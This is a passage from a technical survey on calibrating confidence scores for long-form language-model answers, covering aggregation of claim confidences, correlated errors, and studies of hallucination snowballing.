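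The five models were Llama-2 in two sizes, Vicuna-13B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. All are old, so comparisons between them are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the best ASQA answers but had the worst ECE-M (0.267), while Llama-3-8B had the best (0.143). Training Llama-2-13B on ASQA answers raised self-consistency's correlation from 0.480 to 0.589 but reduced its ECE-M only slightly, from 0.159 to 0.145.

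Later work has taken up the idea only in part. *PIE* (2025) predicts a score for each long answer and an interval that should contain the true score 95% of the time. A small regression model, trained on answers with known scores, makes the predictions from signals such as the agreement among three answers to the same prompt. For biographies written by Llama 3.2 11B, the predicted share of supported facts was typically off by 0.21 to 0.33, depending on the signal used. Most of the intervals were too narrow. On average over all tasks, they contained the true score about 79% of the time with one measure of agreement, but only 6% to 16% of the time with confidences the model had stated in words. *PIE* attributes much of this low coverage to the type of regression. Another type gave better coverage but did worse on other measures.

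*PIE* also uses a score that avoids a weakness of ECE-M, which treats a near miss like a wide one. With $G(x)$ for the forecast probability that the fraction true is at most $x$, the continuous ranked probability score is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \bigl(G(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge F\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

This is the Brier score for the event "the fraction true is at most $x$", integrated over all $x$, so lower is better. If an answer is entirely true, a forecast with all its probability on 0.8 scores 0.2, and one with all its probability on 0 scores 1.

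The original ambiguity remains in *LoVeC* (2025), which trains models to attach a confidence to each sentence and describes it as the estimated probability that the sentence is correct. But it compares this confidence with a factuality score that can be anything from 0 to 1, so a confidence of 0.5 could mean that the sentence is half true or that it has an even chance of being true.

### What the targets leave out

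Under the all-true event, an answer that gives the chemist's birth year as 1934 instead of 1935 fails, just as it would if the model had invented her whole career. Longer answers also have more chances to fail. With the fraction true, one false claim only lowers the score, but the score doesn't show which claim is wrong. A full distribution gives the likely number of false claims but doesn't identify them either.

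Like FActScore, none of the three targets accounts for omissions. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) measures recall by extracting a list of reference facts from retrieved documents and calculating the share that the answer covers. On LongForm, a varied set of writing prompts, the documents supported 33% of GPT-4o-mini's claims, and its answers covered 7% of the reference facts. On LongFact, the figures were 39% and 43%. The support figures are low partly because any claim the documents don't mention counts as unsupported, even if nothing contradicts it. The recall figures depend just as heavily on which documents the search returns.

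### Giving some claims more weight

One response to these complaints is to weight the claims by importance. With a weight $w_i$ for each claim, the target becomes

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If only the claim about the chemist's prize is false, the plain fraction of true claims is 0.80. If that claim has a weight of 4 because the user asked about the prize, and the other four claims have a weight of 1 each, the weighted fraction is 4/8, or 0.50. If a model wrote many such answers, always with only the prize claim wrong and a confidence of 0.80, that confidence would be perfectly calibrated for the plain fraction but 0.30 too high for the weighted one. Weighting changes the target, so anyone who adopts it has to check calibration again.

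Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) show in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* that the plain fraction of true claims changes little when an answer contains a crucial error. A long answer to "How many planets are in the solar system?" can say nine and still score well because the rest of its claims are true. They had GPT-4o write long answers to 6,733 queries and then falsify the most important piece of information in each. For queries with a single correct answer, the average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. GPT-4o also labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important. The share of answers with an unsupported vital claim rose from 45% to 90%. This share measures how often the all-true event fails when applied to the vital claims alone, and it changed much more than the plain fraction did.

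It worked less well for open-ended requests such as biographies, where the share rose from 53% to 74%. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in such an answer as vital, and it isn't obvious whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. For single-answer queries, removing the key information instead of falsifying it lowered the share with an unsupported vital claim from 45% to 42%, so answers that left out what the user had asked for looked slightly better.

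Weighting assumes that someone can judge how much each claim matters before knowing whether it is true. Wanner and colleagues do not specify where the weights should come from, but suspect that they depend on the query and on users' preferences. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the query and for salience to the topic, then add the two ratings with adjustable coefficients. *MAD-Fact* (2025) counts how many expert models mention a fact in their own answers and gives more weight to facts that more models mention. This requires no explicit ratings of importance, but it assumes that the facts models mention most often matter most, and it gives no weight to a fact they all overlook.

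The formula also assumes that importance is additive, so four errors of weight 1 are as bad as one error of weight 4. It gives each claim a fixed weight however wrong the claim is, so a birth year that is off by one year counts as much as one that is off by a century.

### One claim, trivial claims and no claims

If an answer consists of one claim, $F$ can only be 0 or 1. The all-true probability then equals the expected fraction true, and either one determines the full distribution, so "70% confident" has only one meaning. Resin and colleagues confirm that for yes-or-no outcomes the class-wise condition is as strong as auto-calibration. But this case depends on how the answer is split into claims, since the three targets can differ again if a splitter puts Vienna and Austria in separate claims.

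An answer can also be safe because its claims are trivial. A model might write that the chemist was a person, was born, studied and worked in science. It could correctly put the all-true probability and the expected fraction true at 0.99 each, but the reader would learn almost nothing. If the claims are all equally trivial, importance weights don't reveal this problem, because $F_w$ divides by the total weight of the claims present and the weights cancel. Recall would reveal it. Trivial claims can also pad a flawed answer. Adding five true ones to an answer with three true claims out of five raises the fraction true from 0.60 to 0.80, though the all-true event still fails. Weights help in this case, because claims with a weight near zero barely change the weighted fraction.

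A refusal has no claims, so the fraction true is 0/0 and undefined. Taken literally, the event that every claim is true is certain for a refusal, because it contains no false claims. A model that refused every question with a confidence of 1 would then be perfectly calibrated. Evaluators must choose a rule for refusals, and the choice can matter more than the differences between methods. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and 30 of its 60 answers are flawless, the share of flawless responses is 50% if refusals are left out, 70% if they count as flawless and 30% if they count as failures. A rubric like the one for ASQA would presumably give a bare refusal a grade at or near 0.

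## Combining claim confidences into one score

The claim confidences in the answer about the chemist range from 0.60 to 0.90. Combining them into one score for the whole answer requires an aggregation rule. The table shows the results of five such rules. In the weighted mean, the claim about the prize has a weight of 4 and each of the others has a weight of 1.

| Rule | Formula | Result | What it estimates | Condition |
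| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{m}\sum c_i$ | 0.81 | Expected fraction true | None about how the errors are related |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod c_i\right)^{1/m}$ | 0.80 | None of the targets | |
| Weighted mean | $\sum w_i c_i / \sum w_i$ | 0.73 | Expected weighted fraction true | Weights don't depend on the verdicts |
| Minimum | $\min c_i$ | 0.60 | All-true probability | The least certain claim is true only if all the others are |
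| Product | $\prod c_i$ | 0.33 | All-true probability | The claims are independent |

All of this assumes that each confidence is the correct probability for its claim. The product is at most the minimum, which is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the arithmetic mean.

Two answers can also rank differently under different rules. Suppose one answer has four claims at 0.95 and one at 0.30, and another has five claims at 0.80. The first has the higher mean (0.82 against 0.80) but the lower product (0.24 against 0.33). If the claims are independent, the student who wants the gist should take the first answer, and the editor who needs every claim to be right should take the second.

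### Why the mean doesn't need independence

Let $I$ stand for everything known about an answer, including the question, the full text and all the confidences. Suppose that each confidence is the true probability of its claim given all of this, so $c_i = P(y_i = 1 \mid I)$. Since $y_i$ is either 0 or 1, its expected value is also $c_i$. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms depend on each other. This property is the linearity of expectation, and it gives

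$$E[F \mid I] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E[y_i \mid I] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

The mean confidence therefore equals the expected fraction of claims that are true. It is also calibrated for that fraction, because every answer with a mean of 0.81 has an expected fraction of 0.81, so the average over all such answers is 0.81 too. The same argument applies to the weighted mean and the weighted fraction.

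The all-true probability has no such shortcut. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(F = 1 \mid I) = c_1 \times P(y_2 = 1 \mid y_1 = 1, I) \times P(y_3 = 1 \mid y_1 = y_2 = 1, I) \times \cdots$$

Each factor after the first is the probability of a claim given that all the earlier ones are true. If the claims are independent, these factors are $c_2$, $c_3$ and so on. For two claims, the product of the confidences is correct only under independence. With three or more, it could also be correct if dependencies in opposite directions happen to cancel.

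Two claims with a confidence of 0.80 each are enough to show the difference:

| How the errors are related | Both true | One true | Neither true | Expected fraction true | All-true probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Always together | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Never together | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The mean is 0.80, which is the correct expected fraction of true claims in all three cases. The product is 0.64, which is the correct probability that all the claims are true only in the first case. The minimum is 0.80, which is the correct probability only in the second case, but it is always an upper limit because the claims can't all be true unless the least certain one is. A more exact estimate requires some knowledge of how the errors are related.

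### What pooled calibration doesn't guarantee

The linearity result requires each confidence to be right for that claim in that answer. Claim-level calibration is a much weaker property because researchers measure it over claims pooled from all answers.

For example, the claims about the famous and the obscure chemist each had a confidence of 0.80 and were perfectly calibrated when pooled. The mean confidence is therefore 0.80 for both answers, but the fraction of true claims is 0.90 in one and 0.40 in the other. The mean is wrong for both answers because 0.80 is the wrong probability for a claim once we know which chemist it is about. If all answers had the same number of claims, pooled calibration would ensure that the mean confidences were right on average over all answers, but not that answers with a mean of 0.80 were 80% true.

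Errors in the confidences affect the product more than the mean. Suppose all five confidences in the original example are too high by 0.05. The mean should then be 0.76 instead of 0.81, and the product should be 0.24 instead of 0.33, which is nearly 40% too high.

With enough graded answers, one can also recalibrate the combined score by checking how often answers with a given score meet the target. The combining rule then matters only for how it ranks the answers. The product and the geometric mean rank answers with the same number of claims the same way, so after recalibration they are equally good for such answers.

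### One very doubtful claim

The geometric mean corrects the product of the claim confidences for length by taking its nth root, where n is the number of claims. In the chemist example it is 0.80, so five claims at 0.80 each would have the same product as the actual five. The result is no longer the probability of any event, and the same is true of the geometric mean of token probabilities in the LITCAB experiments.

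The geometric mean is close to the ordinary mean when the confidences are similar, but much lower when one of them is near zero. If none of 20 further answers supports the claim about the prize, its agreement score is 0. The geometric mean of the five confidences is then also 0, whatever the other four are, while the ordinary mean is 0.69. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) shows a similar effect with words instead of claims. Its method averages the confidences of each pair of neighbouring words and uses the lowest average as the response's score. Using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one lowered AUROC by about 0.20 on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on source documents.

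The minimum has a different weakness. It depends on a single confidence, which in a long answer is likely to be too low by chance. Suppose the correct confidence for every claim is 0.90, but the method's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05. The minimum will then average about 0.84 for answers with 5 claims and 0.80 for answers with 30. This drop comes only from noise in the estimates, not from the lower all-true probability of longer answers.

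The mean has the opposite problem, since one doubtful claim barely affects it even if that claim is the one the user asked about. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, describe this problem with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Splitting all of its reasoning into claims produces many intermediate steps, which dilute the confidence in the final answer. For example, if 19 steps have a confidence of 0.95 and the final answer has 0.40, the mean is 0.92. They recommend extracting claims only from the final answer, which is equivalent to giving the reasoning steps zero weight in the mean.

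### A comparison that suits the mean

Bouchard and colleagues tested several rules on long answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Their prompts were 500 requests for biographies and FactScore-STEM-Geo, their own set of 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

The pipeline has three stages (splitting, scoring and combining), each with a choice of methods. It splits answers into sentences or claims, with about 25 claims per answer. One of the best scoring methods measures agreement by estimating the probability that each of 10 further answers supports the claim, then averaging these probabilities. Another builds a network that links claims to the answers supporting them, and gives a claim a high score if it is only a few links away from everything else in the network.

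Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each claim with the Wikipedia article on the subject. Bouchard and colleagues evaluated the combined scores by correlating them with the share of claims that the article supported. When they averaged the claim confidences, the best scoring method for each model reached a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 on the biographies, but only 0.37 to 0.62 on FactScore-STEM-Geo. A score with a correlation of 0.74 accounts for a little over half of the variation in factuality between answers, compared with about a seventh at 0.37.

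Bouchard and colleagues also tried the minimum, the geometric mean and a rank-weighted average. The geometric mean and the rank-weighted average each did better than the plain mean in roughly a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method, but the plain mean was best overall. The minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They conclude that a single low-confidence claim is a weak indicator of the whole answer's factuality.

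That conclusion holds for estimating the fraction of claims that are true, but the test favours the mean because each answer's grade is itself the mean of its verdicts. By linearity, the mean of the confidences is the natural estimate of that grade. Suppose one of an answer's 25 claims is false, and the scoring method correctly gives it a confidence of 0.05. The minimum is then 0.05, far below the answer's grade of 0.96. But if an editor needs every claim to be true, this answer fails, so 0.05 is a nearly perfect score and a mean of 0.90 or more is misleading. Bouchard and colleagues themselves suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where catching any unsupported claim matters more than estimating the average.

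Their experiment therefore can't show which rule best estimates the probability that every claim is true. They didn't report results for the product, and the answers they used probably weren't suitable for such a test. Only 65% to 79% of the claims were correct, depending on the model and the prompts, so few answers with 25 claims can have been free of errors. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, since halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

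### Product and minimum in mathematics

In a mathematical solution, one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so a correct final answer roughly indicates that every step is correct. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, compared the product with the minimum in this setting. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to state a confidence for each step of its solution. They had the correct final answers but no labels for the individual steps, so they combined the step confidences into one score and rewarded the model for a good Brier score on the final answer. One version used the product and another used the minimum. A third instead stated a single confidence for the whole solution.

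The table shows how well the resulting confidences predicted a correct final answer on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems.

| Confidence in the solution | Smoothed ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of the steps | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.883 |
| Minimum of the steps | 0.220 | 0.194 | 0.863 |
| Single confidence | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.902 |

The product did better than the minimum on all three measures, though with only 100 problems the smaller differences may be noise. Each row also comes from a separately trained model, so the two rules were applied to different confidences.

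Wu and colleagues found that the steps often weren't independent, because an incorrect solution tends to contain several errors. The product could still give a good result because training can adjust the confidences until their product is about right, but then the individual confidences are wrong. For example, suppose ten steps always succeed or fail together, with a 0.5 probability of success. The right confidence for each step is 0.5, but the product is right only if the model gives each step about 0.93. The results for single steps fit this explanation. When GPT-5 judged each step, the smoothed ECE was 0.311 for the version trained with the product and 0.258 for the one trained with the minimum.

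### Weights based on themes

If a biography has 15 claims about the chemist's research and 2 about her family, the plain mean mostly reflects the research. In *AGSC*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose weighting claims by theme so that minor or irrelevant passages have less influence on the score. Their two-part method generates five answers to a prompt and evaluates the first.

The first part selects what to include. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares each sentence with the other four answers. If the most common result is neutral, AGSC skips the sentence when the probabilities of support and contradiction differ by 0.1 or less, and otherwise splits it into claims. Each remaining sentence or claim gets an uncertainty $u_i$, which is 1 minus its average support.

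The second part sorts these units into themes. Each unit $i$ can belong partly to several themes, and its shares $\gamma_{ik}$ add up to 1. AGSC calculates an average uncertainty for each theme, then averages over the themes, weighting each by its size $M_k = \sum_i \gamma_{ik}$. But these weights cancel out. For $m$ units, the sizes add up to $m$, so

$$\sum_k \frac{M_k}{m}\left(\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}\,u_i\right) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i u_i \sum_k \gamma_{ik} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i u_i$$

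Weighting each theme's mean confidence by its share of the claims gives the plain mean of all the claims. In the chemist's answer, the three claims about her birth have a mean confidence of 0.85, and the two about her career have a mean of 0.75. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives 0.81, as before. Giving both themes equal weight would lower the score to 0.80, because each claim about her career would then count for more than each claim about her birth.

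Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that the themes matter. The table shows how strongly their uncertainty score correlates with the share of supported facts in answers from GPT-4.1-mini.

| Version | Biographies | LongFact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.708 | 0.370 |
| No themes | 0.679 | 0.204 |
| Each unit in one theme only | 0.531 | 0.229 |
| No skipping or splitting | 0.512 | 0.292 |

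The first three versions should have identical scores under the published formula, since a unit's shares add up to 1 even if it belongs to only one theme, so something else must explain the differences. The themes may affect the uncertainties themselves. In one worked example, AGSC gives more weight to comparisons with sentences on the same theme, which would change $u_i$. But according to another example in the same paper, the comparison is always with whole answers.

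The experiments give stronger evidence for skipping and splitting than for weighting, because skipping and splitting change what enters the mean. They also save time. AGSC took about 60% less time than a method that splits every sentence into claims, and its correlation on the biographies was stronger (0.708 against 0.572). Its advantage was smaller elsewhere, and for Llama3-70B on LongFact its correlation was slightly weaker than that of an older method (0.175 against 0.178).

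### Judging the whole answer at once

One can also score a whole answer without combining claim confidences, either by asking the model how confident it is in the answer or by measuring how similar several sampled answers are. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares such scores with averages of claim confidences. The table shows the results for biographies. EigV measures agreement between whole answers, using the similarities between sampled answers. Rank correlation measures how well a score orders the answers by the fraction of their claims that are true.

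| Score | Llama3-8B: ECE | Llama3-8B: rank correlation | Mistral-7B: ECE | Mistral-7B: rank correlation | Qwen2-7B: ECE | Qwen2-7B: rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rating, whole answer | 0.387 | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.423 | 0.243 | 0.482 |
| Self-rating, mean of claims | 0.257 | 0.738 | 0.414 | 0.550 | 0.407 | 0.630 |
| Agreement, whole answer | 0.368 | 0.430 | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.224 | 0.507 |
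| Agreement, mean of claims | 0.056 | 0.798 | 0.085 | 0.749 | 0.054 | 0.724 |

Averaging over claims improved the ranking of the answers in every case and greatly reduced the ECE of agreement. But for Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, the mean of the claim ratings had a higher ECE than a single rating of the whole answer. If a model rates most of its claims too highly, their mean will also be too high.

This comparison also uses the fraction of true claims as its target, which again suits the mean. It may be particularly unfair to another whole-answer score in the paper, the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true, because an answer could reasonably count as true only if all its claims are true. This score had an ECE of about 0.45 for all three models on the biographies.

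Averaging had a smaller advantage in Bouchard and colleagues' experiments. On the biographies, the best whole-answer score was usually BERTScore, which measures text similarity. Its correlation with the share of supported claims was 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 for the best averages of claim scores. Averages of sentence scores rarely beat BERTScore. On FactScore-STEM-Geo, the best score overall for GPT-4o-mini was a whole-answer score that measured how rarely other answers contradicted the original.

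Claim scores also take more computation. Checking each of 25 claims against 10 further answers takes 250 comparisons, and extracting the claims takes an additional call to a language model. But claim scores show which part of the answer is doubtful.

A model that learns to predict whether an entire answer is correct can estimate the probability that all the claims are true without assuming how their errors are related, because the verdicts it learns from already reflect the errors' joint effect. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a single confidence for the whole answer did about as well as the product of the claim confidences, with a slightly higher ECE but a better Brier score and AUROC.

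## Errors that occur together

Multiplying claim confidences gives the right probability that all the claims are true if the claims are independent, meaning that knowing whether one is true doesn't help predict whether the others are. Claims in a long answer are rarely independent, because they share a subject and the model writes each one as a continuation of the text before it. Within-answer correlation measures how strongly claims in the same answer tend to be true or false together. It is 0 for independent claims and 1 when the claims in an answer are always either all true or all false.

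### Where the correlation comes from

Mistaken identity can make many claims in an answer false at once. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.3-70B writing about Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. The model described him as an Irish architect born in Dublin and credited him with a firm, a landmark tower and two awards. All 11 claims were false. Comparing five of the model's answers didn't fully expose the mistake, because three of them called him an architect.

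Errors also occur together, though less strongly, when the model hardly knows a topic, because all of its claims are more likely to be wrong even if none makes another false. In the earlier example of the two chemists, every claim had the same confidence, but claims about the famous chemist were true far more often. Even if errors are independent within each answer, two claims from the same answer have a correlation of 0.25 in the pool, because a false claim makes it more likely that the answer is about the obscure chemist.

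Better confidences would remove this second kind of correlation. If a method gave the claims about each chemist their actual success rate, 0.90 or 0.40, knowing whether one claim was correct would not help predict whether the next one was. Correlation from mistaken identity is harder to remove. If there is a 30% chance that the model has the wrong person, it can lower its confidence in every claim to 0.70, but the claims will still fail together.

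An early error can also cause later ones, which researchers call snowballing. If a model gives the wrong birth year for the chemist, it may use that year to calculate her age when she won the prize and get her age wrong too. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains such cases through associations between pieces of text. In this account, a false premise in the context strengthens the association with further false output.

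### What the confidences settle by themselves

Without any knowledge of how the errors are related, the claim confidences still limit the all-true probability. For $m$ claims with correct confidences $c_i$,

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i-(m-1)\Bigr)\ \le\ P(F=1)\ \le\ \min_i c_i$$

The confidences in the five claims about the chemist add up to 4.05, so the lower limit on the probability that all five are true is 4.05 − 4 = 0.05. The claims' probabilities of being false are 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.40, which add up to 0.95. The probability of at least one false claim can't be higher than 0.95, and it equals 0.95 only if no two claims are ever false in the same answer. The upper limit is still the lowest confidence, 0.60.

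The same five confidences are therefore compatible with any probability from 0.05 to 0.60 that all five claims are true. Their product, 0.33, is one point in that range. An editor who needs the whole answer to be right learns little from these limits, and they are even less informative for longer answers. The lower limit is above zero only if the expected number of false claims is less than one. For ten claims at 0.90, the expected number is exactly one, so the range is 0 to 0.90.

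### Ten claims at 0.9

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how the errors are related. A simple choice is the beta-binomial model, which assumes that each answer has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over numbers from 0 to 1), and that the claims are independent once the rate is fixed. This resembles the case of the unfamiliar topic, where the success rate is low for subjects the language model hardly knows.

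The beta distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and any two claims in an answer have correlation $\rho = 1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. The all-true probability is

$$P(F=1)=\prod_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+k}$$

For a mean of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.3, $\alpha$ is 2.1 and $\beta$ is about 0.23. The first claim is true with probability 0.90. If it is true, the answer probably has a high success rate, so the probability for the second claim rises to 0.93. After nine true claims, the probability for the tenth is 0.98. Multiplying these ten probabilities gives a 0.64 probability that all ten claims are true. If the first claim is false, the probability for the second falls to 0.63.

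The table shows the results for several correlations.

| Correlation | All ten true | Half or more false | Mean fraction true | Standard deviation of fraction true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Correlation between errors doesn't change the mean fraction of claims that are true, by linearity of expectation, but it changes how much answers vary around that mean. At a correlation of 0.3, perfect answers are almost twice as common as under independence, and answers that are at least half wrong are about 40 times as common. This helps the editor but makes the student who wants the gist more likely to read a badly wrong answer. Multiplying the confidences would give 0.35 for answers that are entirely true 64% of the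 time.

The standard deviation comes from a short formula, in which $\mu$ is the mean success rate:

$$\text{SD}(F)=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

The expression in square brackets also appears in the error-bar calculation, where it reduces the effective number of claims. If claims were independent, the standard deviation would approach zero as answers got longer, but at a correlation of 0.3 it never falls below 0.16, however many claims the answer contains.

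### A test on published error rates

Bouchard and colleagues graded their answers both sentence by sentence and claim by claim, which allows a rough test of whether errors in claims are independent. Suppose a sentence is correct exactly when all its claims are, and each claim is independently correct with probability $p$. A sentence with $k$ claims is then correct with probability $p^k$. In the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72.3% of the claims and 46.2% of the sentences were correct. Independence would explain these figures if a sentence contained about 2.4 claims, since $0.723^{2.4} \approx 0.46$.

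The answers averaged 21.82 claims and 4.43 sentences, or 4.9 claims per sentence. If errors in those claims were independent, only about 20% of the sentences would have been correct. The biographies by the other four models show the same pattern.

| Model | Claims correct | Sentences correct | Claims per sentence needed for independence | Actual claims per sentence | Sentences correct if independent |
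| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% | 2.4 | 4.9 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% | 2.7 | 4.5 | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.7% | 34.7% | 2.4 | 4.5 | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.6% | 41.1% | 2.4 | 4.0 | 22% |

On the science and geography questions, sentences would need to average 1.8 to 2.0 claims for the errors to be independent, but they actually averaged between 4.6 and 6.6.

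In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of about 0.43 between claims in the same sentence would reproduce the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That number probably overstates how much the model's own errors cluster, because some of the clustering comes from the way sentences are split into claims. The splitting prompt includes an example in which one sentence about an astronaut yields three nested claims: that he was a Command Module Pilot, that he was one for Apollo 11, and that he was one for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the first is false, the other two must also be false.

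The calculation also assumes that every sentence has the average number of claims. If half the sentences had two claims and half had eight, and errors were still independent, we would expect 30% of the sentences to be correct, not 20%.

The two accuracies aren't strictly comparable either, because Bouchard and colleagues selected and graded sentences and claims differently. They discarded subjective claims but kept all sentences, so a sentence could be marked wrong for a value judgment that no graded claim contained. This would make the correlation look weaker than it is. But a grader may also overlook one wrong detail in a long sentence, which would make the correlation look stronger. These effects seem unlikely to explain the whole gap for all five models on both sets of questions, but they mean that 0.43 can't be treated as a measurement.

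### Questions designed to produce a snowball

None of this shows whether early errors cause later ones. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, designed an experiment in which they could catch a model defending its own mistake. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, each with the same correct answer throughout the set:

- Is a given number prime? (It always is.)
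- Did a US senator ever represent a given state and attend a given college? (None did.)
- Can one get from one city to another using a list of 12 flights? (One never can.)

Justifying a wrong answer to any of these questions requires a specific false claim, such as that a prime number has a particular factor. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 wasn't prime because it was 13 × 745. When asked in a separate session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it answered no.

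GPT-4 and ChatGPT began more than 95% of their replies with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.9%. Zhang and colleagues then showed each model its own false supporting claims in isolation. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its claims and ChatGPT 67%. Evidently, the models could reject these claims and made them only because an earlier "yes" or "no" had committed them to a wrong answer.

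These percentages may somewhat overstate the models' ability to recognize false claims. Every claim in the second stage was false, so a model inclined to say "no" would do well without knowing anything. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the error rate to zero on the senators and to at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. But in most of the remaining failures, a mistake in the reasoning led to further mistakes that the model could recognize when asked about them separately.

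Both models are now several generations old, and Zhang and colleagues chose the questions because a model of that time couldn't answer them in one step. The experiment therefore shows that snowballing is possible but doesn't measure how common it is in, for example, biographies. They only hypothesized that it also occurs in open-ended text.

### Looking for snowballs in ordinary answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the effect in long answers from open models, mainly the Qwen3 family. The paper is a single-author preprint. Claude judged the claims using web search, and no human checked its verdicts. The table shows how often a claim was false after a true claim and after a false one. "Mixed" answers contain at least one true and one false claim.

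| Model | All answers: after true | All answers: after false | Mixed answers: after true | Mixed answers: after false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 95% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44% | 84% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 75% | 39% | 60% |

If errors are equally common in both positions, the difference between "after true" and "after false" is the correlation between neighbouring claims. The correlation is then roughly 0.2 for the smallest model and 0.4 for the other two, so the 0.3 in the ten-claim example is plausible. But neighbouring claims may be more closely related than distant ones, and these figures don't account for the confidences. Some of the correlation would disappear if the confidences were lower for unfamiliar topics.

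Chakrabarti emphasizes the ratio between the two rates. Across all answers, a claim was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, depending on the model. In mixed answers, the ratio rose from 1.08 for the 0.6B model to 1.71 for the 8B model. From this, he argues that errors snowball faster in larger models. But the ratio has a lower maximum when errors are common. The smallest model made a false claim 74% of the time after a true one, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35.

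The restriction to mixed answers, which is meant to remove the influence of topic difficulty, removes only part of it. A model that gets some claims right must know something about the topic, but how much it knows can still vary. Suppose 20% of claims are false in half of the mixed answers and 60% are false in the other half, with independent errors within each answer. A claim is then false 50% of the time after a false claim and 33% of the time after a true one. The ratio is 1.5, well within the observed range, even though no error caused another.

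His statistical model of errors by position confirms that answers differ greatly in accuracy. On LongFact++, the set of open-domain questions he used for the ratios, the standard deviation between answers was about 1.2 on the log-odds scale for most models. If 80% of the claims in a typical answer are true, then about 55% are true in an answer one standard deviation worse, and about 93% in an answer one standard deviation better.

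Errors also became more common towards the end of an answer. For Qwen3-32B on LongFact++, the share of false claims rose from about 11% at the start to 28% at the end. Snowballing would produce such a rise, but *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) sets out two other possible causes. The growing context may make accuracy harder to maintain, or a model may state its most reliable facts first and then run out of them. In the second case, late claims would be less accurate even if every early claim were true.

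To test causation, Chakrabarti intervened while the model was writing. He compared the probabilities that this model and a larger reference model gave to each candidate token. Between a false claim and the next claim, he reduced the chance of tokens on which the disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, so the second error was often avoidable at that point, which fits snowballing. But this doesn't prove that the first error caused the second, because the adjustment adds information from the larger model just before the smaller one makes its next claim.

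### Carrying doubt from one claim to the next

If early errors do spoil later claims, doubt about an early claim should lower the confidence in what follows. Fan and colleagues built this idea into IUQ, short for Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification. It has five steps:

1. The model writes five answers to the same prompt, and splits each into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes up to three questions that the claim would answer.
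3. It answers each question several times in separate sessions, without seeing the original text.
4. It estimates how far these new answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The average contradiction, from 0 to 1, is the doubt $d_i$ about claim $i$.
5. It adds up the doubts about the claim and all earlier ones, with less weight for those further back.

The last step uses an exponential decay:

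$$W_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i} d_j\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

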